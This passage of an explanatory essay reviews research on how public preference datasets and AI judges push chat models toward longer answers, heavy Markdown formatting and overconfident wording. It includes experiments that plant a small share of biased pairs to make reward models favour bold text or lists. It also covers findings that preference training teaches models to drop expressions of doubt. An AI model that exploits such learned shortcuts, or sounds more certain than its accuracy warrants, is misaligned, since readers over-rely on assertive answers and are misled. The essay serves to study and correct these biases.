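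To see how the reward models learn, Singhal and colleagues also passed the data through each model five times and recorded, for every pair, how much higher it scored the chosen answer than the rejected one. Most of these gaps stayed near zero, meaning that the model never learned to tell the two answers apart. When a model was confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not that was the chosen one. The models therefore seem to learn to favor length from a fairly small set of easy pairs, before any reinforcement learning begins.

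The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, even though the longer answer wins least often there. So how often the longer answer wins is a poor guide to how wordy a model will become. Whether the labels contain another pattern as easy to learn as length may matter more.

### How strongly other datasets favour length

The published figures for the datasets that developers reuse most are mainly average response lengths. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) gives them for HH-RLHF and OpenAI's summarisation data, and *RLHF Workflow* (2024) gives them for HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback.

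| Dataset | Judge | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People | 79.6 tokens | 75.7 tokens | 5% | Park and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF, version with about 115,000 pairs | People | 82.2 tokens | 73.6 tokens | 12% | *RLHF Workflow* |
| OpenAI's summarisation data | People | 37.9 tokens | 35.2 tokens | 8% | Park and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 279.5 tokens | 211.1 tokens | 32% | *RLHF Workflow* |

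The two figures for HH-RLHF probably differ because the smaller version, judging by its size, contains only the helpful part. The harmless part seems to favor shorter answers. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on the harmlessness labels, it tended to give longer answers lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.3. They point out that a short answer, such as a refusal, is often harmless.

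A few very long chosen answers can also raise the average, so it doesn't show how often the longer answer wins. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, extracted 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs with a longer chosen answer and 27,000 with a shorter one. If they took both sets from the 61,000-pair version they used for training, the longer answer won at most 56% of its pairs. UltraFeedback's large gap in average length would then come more from how much longer the answers are when they win than from how often longer answers win.

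UltraFeedback's answers come from a pool of models, so some of the gap may exist because stronger models write longer answers. But GPT-4 also prefers longer answers when the same model wrote them all. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had one small model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, then had GPT-4 compare pairs of these answers in both orders. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large.

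The longer blog posts may have been better, so Saito and colleagues also compared GPT-4's choices with the human labels in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 mostly agreed with the annotators when they had chosen the longer answer, but often picked the longer answer when they had chosen the shorter one. On a scale where zero means agreement doesn't depend on length, GPT-4's bias was 0.328 and GPT-3.5's was 0.428.

An AI judge can therefore add to people's existing preference for longer answers. Saito and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have learned this preference from human labels in its own training data. If so, models trained on UltraFeedback have inherited it from an older dataset that outsiders cannot examine.

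The length preference in an AI-labelled dataset depends partly on which model labelled it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares five models and finds that most favour longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favours concise ones. All five usually preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was a cut-off version of it, but this is a reasonable preference because the cut-off answer was incomplete.

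Developers can also introduce a preference for length when they prepare the data. UltraFeedback records scores, and turning scores into pairs requires a rule for ties. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) counts the longer of two tied answers as the better one.

### What happens with far more data

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, 150 times as many as in Singhal and colleagues' Stack dataset. The largest *WorldPM* model had 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many as Llama-7B.

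They split held-out pairs by whether the chosen answer was the longer or the shorter one. Very early in training, the model got 82% of the pairs with a longer chosen answer right, but only 57% of those with a shorter one. A model that always preferred the longer answer would get 100% and 0%, so this one was already using information other than length. With further training, the 82% stayed about the same, while the 57% rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Each further gain of the same size therefore required multiplying the data by about the same factor.

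Voters on StackExchange tend to favour longer answers, but the choices of Wang and colleagues' reward models followed length more closely than the votes did. Larger models and those trained on more data relied less on length. Wang and colleagues also had the reward models pick the best of 256 answers from a Qwen chat model. With more training data, the models picked shorter answers on average, and the 72-billion-parameter model picked shorter answers than the 7-billion-parameter one.

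As in the earlier Llama-7B results, the reward models learned length first and had more trouble with everything else. The public preference datasets are tens or hundreds of times smaller than WorldPM's, so a reward model trained on one of them may stop learning while it still relies heavily on length. This is only an inference, because forum answers differ from chatbot answers, and a complete run on a small dataset is not the same as the start of a very long one.

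The care taken over the labels may also matter. Wang and colleagues measured how much adding length and three formatting features to their models' scores improved predictions of the labels in several test sets. The improvement was small for HelpSteer2, whose annotators followed specific guidelines and had to reach a consensus, but substantial for LMArena's votes and for labels from GPT-4.

### Do longer answers deserve to win?

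Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that judges prefer longer answers mainly because these usually contain more information. They used GPT-4 both to write answers and to judge them. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But an answer pasted three times in a row lost to the original, as did answers filled out with broad, unrelated detail.

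People preferred the detailed answer to the ordinary one 61.6% of the time and the concise answer only 10.8% of the time, similar to GPT-4's 65.8% and 16.0%. So when an annotator chooses the longer answer, the label may correctly record what the annotator wanted rather than being an artifact.

The experiment doesn't show that readers needed the extra information, because asking for more detail increased both the length and the content of the answers. When Hu and colleagues compared the detailed answers with GPT-4 answers of about the same length, people preferred the detailed ones 56.0% of the time, so about half their earlier margin above 50% disappeared. Longer answers were also sometimes too long. For a question about whether a tweet was offensive, people preferred a much shorter answer to the one GPT-4 chose, which had hundreds of words of reasoning.

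Some of the preference for long answers in real datasets is also error, like the label on the long, inaccurate citizenship answer in HH-RLHF. A reward model cannot easily distinguish long answers that won because they were informative from those that won because the annotator was careless. Hu and colleagues tested ten commonly used reward models on the concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and all ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest.

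Even a reasonable preference can turn into a bad habit if a model applies it everywhere. Xiao and Aranguri observed that OLMo 2 gave a wordier reply to "Hello" after DPO. More information may well improve an answer about immigration law, but it can't be the reason for a wordier reply to a greeting.

A widespread taste for detail would also weaken the case for shared datasets, just as the widespread taste for formatting does.

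### Does DPO lengthen answers by itself?

DPO treats the change in an answer's probability during training as a reward. A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, so on a logarithmic scale the reward is a sum:

r(answer) = β · Σ log [π(token) / π_ref(token)]

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β controls how far the model can move from that copy. DPO then minimises the same loss used to train a reward model.

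Lu and colleagues argue that this sum gives longer answers an unfair advantage. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.05. A chosen answer of 300 tokens then has a reward of 1.5, and a rejected answer of 100 tokens has a reward of 0.5. The difference of 1 gives a 73% probability that the chosen answer is better. If the short answer were the chosen one, the probability would be 27%. Every token changed by the same amount, so the difference in reward comes entirely from length.

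*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Lu et al., 2024) offers a proof that DPO is sensitive to length and concludes that pairs with a longer chosen answer have too much influence on training. But the size of the effect is hard to predict from the formula. DPO gives each pair a weight of σ(−lead), which is 0.27 when the long answer in the example is the chosen one and 0.73 when the short one is. This weighting partly offsets the advantage of having more tokens, except at the very start of training, when every lead is zero and all pairs have the same weight.

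DPO can lengthen answers far more than the length gap in the data would suggest. When Park and colleagues used it to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF and on the summarisation data, its answers became about twice as long as those in the datasets. On HH-RLHF, its answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of the first pass through the data, and they kept getting longer with further training.

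Park and colleagues then checked how the DPO reward depended on answer length. They found little or no relationship for the answers in the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward for answers written by the trained model. They attribute the model's behaviour to answers unlike those it was trained on. If the sum over tokens fully explained this behaviour, one might expect the reward to rise with length for the dataset's answers too.

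Experiments by Singhal and colleagues help to separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. They trained models with DPO on the same three datasets they had used for PPO. The average answer grew from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. PPO lengthened the answers more in every case, even though its reward model gives the whole answer a single score. Answers can therefore grow wordy without DPO's sum over tokens.

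They also ran PPO with a reward model trained on harmlessness labels instead. The answers did not get longer, although some began to look strange. Together with the result from the balanced version of Stack, this shows that whether PPO lengthens answers depends on what the labels reward.

The evidence that DPO itself contributes to wordiness is weaker. Lu and colleagues changed the loss to use an equal number of randomly sampled tokens from each answer, and they report much less verbosity on the same data. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* reports answers 10–40% shorter after a different change to the loss. But making training less sensitive to length should shorten answers even if the preference for long answers came from the labels, so these results don't prove that DPO created it.

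Lu and colleagues also ran DPO separately on UltraFeedback pairs where the chosen answer was longer and on pairs where it was shorter, and they present the resulting rewards as evidence that the algorithm is biased. But the labels in the two sets favour opposite lengths, so this comparison mixes the effect of the data with that of the algorithm. A cleaner test would run DPO on pairs balanced for length and check whether the answers still get longer.

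### From small experiments to released models

The retraining experiments are strong evidence that preference data can cause wordiness, but they used a small model from 2023, and balancing the data clearly solved the problem on only one of three datasets. In most of the audits, longer answers win more often, or the winning answers are at least longer on average, but these results don't predict how much longer a model's answers will become. Min and colleagues' influence estimates add some evidence that particular labels in HH-RLHF lead a reward model to favour length over accuracy. The comparison of concise and detailed answers is the weakest evidence for an artifact, because the answers differed in content as well as length.

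The Allen Institute released downloadable versions of Tulu 2, an earlier family of models, from before and after DPO training on UltraFeedback. Hu and colleagues compared them at three sizes and found that the average answer grew from 204 to 283 words in the 7-billion-parameter model, from 193 to 277 in the 13-billion one, and from 184 to 267 in the 70-billion one. Answers therefore grew by about 40% during a single training stage with a known dataset, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the dataset's labels from that of DPO itself.

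The same DPO stage raised the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 by 8.3 percentage points on the usual test, and by 7.0 points when GPT-4's answers were about as long as the model's own. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Wordiness therefore explains only part of the improvement, whereas in the WebGPT experiment it explained nearly all of the gain in reward.

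Park and colleagues suspected that many other open models had the same problem. In early 2024, nine of the ten highest-ranked models on Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models had used DPO. The best open models could match leading commercial ones on a test judged by an AI model, but fell behind when the scores were corrected for length. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show which dataset made any particular model wordy.

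There is little public evidence about answer length in chat models released in 2025 and 2026, and most of it is indirect. Alibaba's researchers added WorldPM to the training of their own models and reported gains of 4–8% on internal tests, but those tests measured quality, not length. WorldPM's shift towards shorter answers and Claude Sonnet 4's preference for concise ones suggest that some newer reward models and AI judges could make chat models less wordy. A model that picks short answers when judging may still write long ones, so researchers would have to measure the length of chat models' own answers before and after preference training, as Hu and colleagues did for Tulu 2.

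## Do preference datasets explain lists, headings and bold text?

Chat models format their answers with Markdown, plain-text symbols that websites display as headings, bullet points and bold type. A program can count these symbols as easily as words. But longer answers tend to contain more of them, so an apparent preference for formatting may be a preference for length.

### Which datasets reward formatting

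Movva and colleagues separate the effect of formatting from that of length by holding length constant. On LMArena, Markdown-style headings, lists and bold text raise an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points, more than any other feature they found there. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers the win rate by 48 points. In the Tulu 3 mixture, where GPT-4o judged the answers, leaving out Markdown lowers it by 13 points.

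The preference for formatting isn't uniform. On LMArena and PRISM, answers without lists or multiple steps gain 5 or 6 points, although the features behind this result also describe giving one answer instead of several options. None of the 24 features that Movva and colleagues report for HH-RLHF concerns formatting. The answers in HH-RLHF come from Anthropic's 2022 models, and if they rarely differ in formatting, a model can't learn much about it from the labels. HH-RLHF has the longest record of reuse, but it is an unlikely source of this habit.

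Annotators also disagree about formatting more than about any other feature in Community Alignment. The dataset records who made each judgement, so Movva and colleagues could rerun their regression with a separate weight on prose for each annotator. Assuming these weights are normally distributed, they estimate a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. The negative mean shows that annotators prefer lists on average, but they estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. The preference varies with age, education and gender. An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is reading, so it will tend to favour lists even for readers who prefer paragraphs.

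Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, audited a wider range of patterns. They counted length, lists, bold, exclamation marks, emojis, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure" in four collections:

- about 50,000 votes from LMArena;
- about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback;
- a mixture of 700,000 pairs that includes HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF;
- about 170,000 comparisons from AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own.

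Both people and GPT-4 favoured longer answers, bold, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings, and GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but people did not. These preferences were weaker in UltraFeedback, even though GPT-4 labelled it. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 scored each answer separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, and the label came from the average of those scores. If they are right, developers can reduce a judge's preference for formatting by asking it more specific questions.

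### How few pairs it takes to bias a reward model

Zhang and colleagues tested judges directly by taking answers that contained a pattern, such as bold text or a list, and removing it. This produced 200 pairs per pattern, with the same content in both versions. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 80% of pairs and the plain one in 1%, and called the rest ties. It favored lists less often, choosing the version with a list in 44.5% of pairs and the version without one in 2.5%.

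Five of the six open models tested chose the bold version at least 77% of the time. The sixth, Zephyr, a chat model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, chose it only 37.5% of the time. The paper gives conflicting figures for Zephyr's preference for lists, 50% and 82%, so that result is hard to use.

They then tested how much biased data it takes to make a reward model favour a format. They started with 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs in which GPT-4's scores for the two answers differed by more than one point, and removed the examples that contained the pattern being tested. To the remaining data they added pairs in which the chosen answer had the formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, with different amounts of this added data and tested them on the 200 pairs. A reward model that ignores formatting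 should choose the formatted version about half the time.

| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version chosen, after planting bold | List version chosen, after planting lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

Planted pairs making up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, raised the choice of lists by 20 points. For bold, the same share made a difference that could easily be chance, since there were only 200 test pairs, but 0.70%, or at most about 500 pairs, produced a strong preference.

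The planted pairs were unusually easy to learn from. The two answers in each pair differed only in formatting, so nothing else could explain the preference, and the deletions had removed the examples that might have taught the reward model the opposite. In a real dataset, the answer with a list often differs in content and length too, and is sometimes the rejected one. The experiment therefore shows how sensitive a reward model is to a consistent pattern, but not that any public dataset contains a pattern this consistent.

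In the same study, Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model on UltraFeedback without first deleting the formatted answers. It chose bold 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. When they deleted every pair containing either format, the figures fell to 49.0% and 52.5%. They describe the first run only as the earlier set-up without the deletions, which seems to mean that it had no planted pairs. If so, the reward model learned to favour formatting from UltraFeedback's own formatted answers, even though the audit had found only a mild preference in the labels.

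There are two reasons for caution. The deletion removed 57% of the pairs, and the study didn't compare this with removing the same number at random. Zephyr was also trained on UltraFeedback but didn't favour bold. It used a different base model and training method, so a dataset's effect on formatting may depend heavily on both.

### From the reward model to the chat model

Zhang and colleagues next used their reward models to train chat models. In the first experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts. A reward model picked the best and worst, which became the chosen and rejected answers for DPO. They did this with four reward models: one trained without planted pairs, one with planted bold, one with planted lists, and one with both. Bold and lists became more common in all four cases.

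The increase with the unplanted reward model is the most surprising, because that model barely favoured either format. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting formatted examples is not enough to solve the problem. One possible reason is that a chat model's formatted answers also tend to be longer or more thorough, so a reward model can favour them for those qualities rather than for the formatting.

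Llama-3-8B-Instruct already used a lot of formatting, and Meta hasn't released its preference data. The second experiment therefore used a version of Llama-3-8B that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. This model was then trained with three methods, each using the reward model with both kinds of planted pairs. In ordinary DPO, the model wrote all its answers before training began. In iterative DPO, it trained in three rounds and wrote new answers for each. The third method was PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from the experiments on length.

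The table also includes two models that other groups trained from the same starting point. Their reward models were trained on larger collections that include UltraFeedback but not the planted pairs.

| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, planted pairs | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO, planted pairs | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO, planted pairs | 22.7% | 46.9% |
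| Iterative DPO, by the *RLHF Workflow* group | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| PPO, by the OpenRLHF project | 7.9% | 57.4% |

The last two rows show that formatting can increase without anyone deliberately adding examples that favor it. Training on ordinary preference data, much of it from public datasets, was accompanied by a similar rise in lists and, in one case, a larger rise in bold text. These rows are close to released-model tracing, since the starting model and the training stage are both known. They don't identify which preference pairs were responsible or show what would have happened with different data.

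Lists and bold text also seem to have different origins. The starting model already used lists in more than a quarter of its answers, so part of that habit came from earlier training. It almost never used bold, so nearly all the bold text appeared during preference training. This fits the bold section titles that Xiao and Aranguri saw in OLMo 2 after DPO.

### Taking style out of the rankings

LMArena ranks chat models by votes, so a preference for formatting can also affect which models rank highest. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group then running the site, tried to measure and remove this effect with a method called style control, described in *Does style matter?* (2024).

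The normal ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with one strength score β for each chat model instead of a reward for each answer. Style control adds four features of the answers:

P(left answer wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ · z)

Here z contains the differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold elements, and γ contains a weight for each. LMSYS divide each difference by the total for the two answers, so 40 tokens against 20 is a large difference and 520 against 500 is a small one. The regression estimates the strengths and the style weights together. A model that wins mainly by writing long, heavily formatted answers should therefore get a lower strength score.

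Controlling for both length and Markdown changed the rankings considerably. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Controlling for Markdown alone would have put Claude 3 Opus 8th, and controlling for length alone would have put it 14th.

In LMSYS's analysis, length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. If one unit of each feature is a standard deviation, an answer with a one-unit advantage in length would beat one from an equally strong model about 56% of the time. With the same advantage in lists, it would win just under 51% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers.

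This is hard to reconcile with the 19-point gain that Movva and colleagues found on the same website, since they also controlled for length. The two studies used different releases of the votes, and Movva and colleagues left out maths and coding prompts. They also measured formatting as a single feature, while LMSYS used three separate counts.

The most important difference is probably that the LMSYS regression includes the strength of the model that wrote each answer. If strong models use more Markdown, a regression without this term will attribute some of their wins to formatting, and 19 points would overestimate how much voters care about formatting. The 19-point figure may still be the better estimate of how much a reward model learns to favor formatting, because a reward model normally isn't given the name of the model that wrote an answer and can also attribute those wins to formatting.

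Neither study can show how much voters care. LMSYS acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that length may correlate with real quality, and they hoped to run randomised trials. A later extension, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also controls for emojis and emotional tone.

### Do people simply like lists?

Reward models that favour lists may have correctly learned what people prefer, rather than an artifact of the data. Structured answers beat unstructured ones 65.5% of the time in the Skywork data. In the controlled test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people favoured the list versions about as often as reward models did, and the two disagreed less about structure than about any of the other four features tested.

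Some of the reasons people give for preferring formatted answers are good. One Community Alignment annotator, choosing between plans for a long bicycle tour, preferred the list because it made the route easier to follow. A good reason is harder to find in one of the AlpacaEval comparisons that Zhang and colleagues reprint. Two models had to assign a news headline to a category and both answered "Arts & Culture", but GPT-4 preferred the answer in bold.

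Whether a preference for formatting is an artifact also depends on what the label was supposed to measure. LMArena asks visitors which answer they prefer, so if they like headings, their votes record that correctly. UltraFeedback's labels were supposed to measure qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Bold type can't make an answer more truthful, so a higher truthfulness score for it would be an artifact. A higher helpfulness score would be one too, unless the bold type helped the reader.

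Zhang and colleagues give two examples where formatting seems to have outweighed content. In one, a user asks what the last word spoken at the end of the world will be. GPT-4 chose an answer that drew on the Bible and Dostoevsky over a list of imagined scenarios, but chose the scenarios when they had numbers and bold labels. The examples were selected and the judge was an AI, so they don't show how often this happens or whether people do the same.

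They also found that a reward model can work well without this preference. They trained one to produce separate scores for quality and formatting, and penalised it when the quality score rose or fell with the amount of formatting. It then chose the answer with bold text 50.5% of the time and the answer with lists 53.0% of the time, and did about as well as before on a standard test of reward models. But they had removed the test pairs in which only one answer had the formatting, so the result doesn't show whether readers would miss the lists.

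I think the most plausible explanation is part real preference and part artifact. People like lists for many questions, and models also use them for questions where prose would be better. The prompts make this more likely, because requests for information far outnumber role play, editing and brainstorming in datasets such as UltraFeedback. A reward model is therefore trained on many examples where a list helps and few where it gets in the way, such as a letter of condolence or an argument whose steps depend on each other.

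A better experiment would show people the same content as prose and as a list, in random order, for many kinds of prompt, and then have a reward model score the same pairs. If the model scored lists higher only for the prompts where people preferred them, it would have learned people's actual preference. If it scored lists higher by the same margin for condolence letters as for travel plans, it would have applied that preference too broadly. If people showed no preference for either format, the pattern in the original labels would have arisen because the answers with lists happened to be better or longer.

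The average reported by Bharadwaj and colleagues can't separate the first two cases, because they tested this feature on 100 single-sentence questions from LMArena. Researchers would also need to measure whether readers understand or remember more from the list, since people can like a format that doesn't help them. To connect the result to chat models, they could then retrain one with added preference pairs that favor prose where readers prefer it, and check whether the model stops using lists there but still uses them for travel plans.

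## Do preference datasets explain hedging and overconfidence?

People who complain that chat models hedge may mean any of three behaviours. A model may admit ignorance, for example by saying it isn't sure what the capital of Palau is. It may qualify an answer, for example by saying the best laptop depends on your needs. Or it may stay neutral on a contested topic such as abortion. A judge could easily dislike admissions of ignorance and welcome neutrality, so the same dataset can discourage one kind of hedging and encourage another.

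Movva and colleagues found features related to all three. As before, the win-rate changes hold length constant.

| Behaviour | Dataset | What the answer does | Win-rate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting ignorance | HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 points |
| Admitting ignorance | PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 points |
| Qualifying | LMArena | Uses disclaimers, hypotheticals and other noncommittal framing | −21 points |
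| Qualifying | Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 points |
| Qualifying | PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 points |
| Qualifying | PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses tentative instead of assertive language | +3 points |
| Qualifying | Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 point (not significant) |
| Staying neutral | PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 points |
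| Staying neutral | PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Staying neutral | PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 points |

### Admitting ignorance

The 14-point penalty in HH-RLHF comes from a feature that is active in 23% of the pairs. Giving advice directly instead of asking a clarifying question raises the win rate by another 7 points. Many of these choices were probably sensible, because the feature covers deflection as well as doubt, and Anthropic's 2022 models sometimes replied that they didn't understand a clear question. But Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model may learn to penalize any expression of uncertainty, even when the chat model doesn't know the answer.

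Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for overconfidence in released models and then tried to find its source. They asked nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families, all available in 2023, 284 multiple-choice questions using 49 prompts. They counted "strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain", and "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure, maybe", in the answers.

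With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for one, 65% did. Averaged over the prompts, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Only 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

In a separate experiment, 25 people saw trivia questions with the opening words of an AI system's answer, and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty, but looked up about 90% of the answers that expressed doubt. So even if training only removes expressions of doubt, without adding claims of certainty, readers will take the model to be more confident.

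Zhou and colleagues then compared models from different stages of training. The original GPT-3 and a version with supervised fine-tuning used more weakeners than strengtheners. The version that had also been through reinforcement learning from human feedback used more strengtheners than weakeners. Llama 2's chat models generally differed from its base models in the same way, although the smallest chat model still used more weakeners.

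Next they tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, on questions about capital cities with answers worded in 30 different ways. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers with strengtheners 0.82, and answers with weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these gaps mean that the reward model would prefer an answer with a strengthener to one with a weakener 94% of the time, and a plain answer to one with a strengthener 96% of the time. Plain answers are also shorter, which may partly explain their higher scores, but brevity can't easily explain the gap between strengtheners and weakeners.

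The last step was an audit of the four datasets behind that reward model: HH-RLHF, WebGPT, OpenAI's summarisation data and a synthetic dataset. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. The judges therefore disliked expressions of doubt and, to a lesser extent, expressions of certainty.

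The evidence links the labels to the behaviour of chat models through a reward model, and part of it involves a model with documented training data. All four datasets seem to be among the seven public sources that Meta listed for Llama 2's reward models. But Meta also used its own comparisons, and expressions of doubt lose only slightly more often than they win in the public data, which is a small tilt compared with the gap in the reward scores. By contrast, the planted pairs that taught a reward model to favour bold text all preferred the bold version.

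The audit also doesn't control for accuracy. A doubtful answer may have lost because it was wrong, since models tend to express doubt when they know less. In the multiple-choice test, only 32% of answers with weakeners were correct.

Movva and colleagues cite this study as evidence that training on HH-RLHF increases overconfidence, but its experiments don't establish this. Zhou and colleagues compared existing models and did not train one with and without the suspect pairs. They mention swapping labels as a possible remedy but warn that it could introduce new biases. Training a model on the swapped labels would also provide the missing experiment.

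### Why judges favour assertive answers

Annotators may prefer confident answers because confidence makes errors harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by varying how assertive answers were. They asked five models to summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to make the models sound authoritative and persuasive, or cautious and uncertain, as if they didn't know the topic. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the answers' quality, marked errors and judged assertiveness. To estimate the true error rate, the researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

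Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. These results exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of answers under the cautious instruction.

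This is better evidence about judges than an audit can provide, because the researchers changed the tone themselves. But their instruction also changed the content, so the test isn't a perfect counterfactual. They also found a correlation of 0.68 between an answer's assertiveness and its overall quality rating, though this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect, and factual errors had a much smaller one. A model that doesn't know an answer would therefore often get a higher rating by guessing confidently than by declining, provided that the judge doesn't check the answer.

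None of these ratings came from a widely reused dataset. As with formatting, chat models could share this habit because their judges have similar biases, not because the models share data.

### Reward models and stated confidence

Some users ask a model to rate its confidence, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that preference training also affects these ratings. They used a test of common-sense knowledge to compare a version of Llama-3-8B before and after PPO, and Tulu 2 before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. Both models gave a range of scores before this training and mostly high scores after it.

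To find out why, the researchers took answers from a standard test of reward models and added a line stating a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of an answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even if the answer was the worse one in its original pair.

They then corrected the reward model and repeated the training. For each pair in a mixture of public datasets, they made copies of both answers with high and low confidence scores. They trained the reward model to prefer the high score on the chosen answer and the low score on the rejected one. The table shows the results when Llama-3-8B answered the common-sense questions directly. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

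| Version of Llama-3-8B | Calibration error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 20.8 points | 71.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 17.3 points | 76.4% |
| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 22.2 points | 77.5% |
| The same, with the corrected reward model | 12.1 points | 77.1% |

The important comparison is between the last two rows, which differ only in the reward model. Correcting the reward model nearly halved the calibration error and barely affected accuracy.

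The first two rows show that preference training doesn't always make calibration worse. Leng and colleagues describe ordinary PPO as harming calibration, but this model's calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons, covering six test sets and two ways of prompting. More correct answers can narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy even if a model becomes more confident. When some of the training prompts asked for a confidence score, the error was higher than before PPO in nine of the twelve comparisons, probably because the reward model's bias can't affect stated scores much unless the chat model states some during training.

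The experiment shows that preference pairs can correct the reward models' bias toward high confidence scores, but not that they caused it. Leng and colleagues note that existing preference datasets generally don't contain confidence scores, so the labels probably didn't teach this bias directly. The reward models may have learned to penalize expressions of doubt in general, and therefore penalize low confidence scores too. The underlying language models may also associate high scores with good answers, because people usually give high scores to things they like.

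A similar experiment with DPO gives another reason for caution. A Mistral model already trained with DPO had a calibration error of 17.7 points on the common-sense questions. Further training with the confidence-labelled pairs lowered this to 5.1 points. But Leng and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO on the same collection to measure the effect of extra data, and this lowered the error to 11.6 points. About half the improvement therefore didn't depend on teaching the model when to be confident.

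### Saying that it depends

The evidence on qualified answers is more mixed, but gives little reason to think judges encourage them. LMArena voters strongly disliked noncommittal framing, and Reddit users preferred definitive answers. The two results for PKU-SafeRLHF conflict. The larger one favours definitive answers, but it combines hedging with refusing, so it may reflect a dislike of refusals. The smaller one favours qualified answers, but it may be noise, since fewer than half of that dataset's features reliably predict the label.

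In Community Alignment, judges were close to indifferent about whether an answer depended on the user's circumstances, but at least one annotator did care. When comparing answers about how well you need to speak a country's language to get a job there, this annotator chose one that said an intermediate level is enough for most positions, but senior or research jobs may need an advanced one. The annotator liked the distinction and found another answer too strict.

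A qualification helps when it says which circumstances matter and how, which "It depends on your situation" does not. If judges like specific qualifications and dislike vague ones, a feature that counts both as hedging could easily show no effect on average. A reward model could still learn the difference, but a finding of no overall preference gives no reason to expect a chat model to qualify everything.

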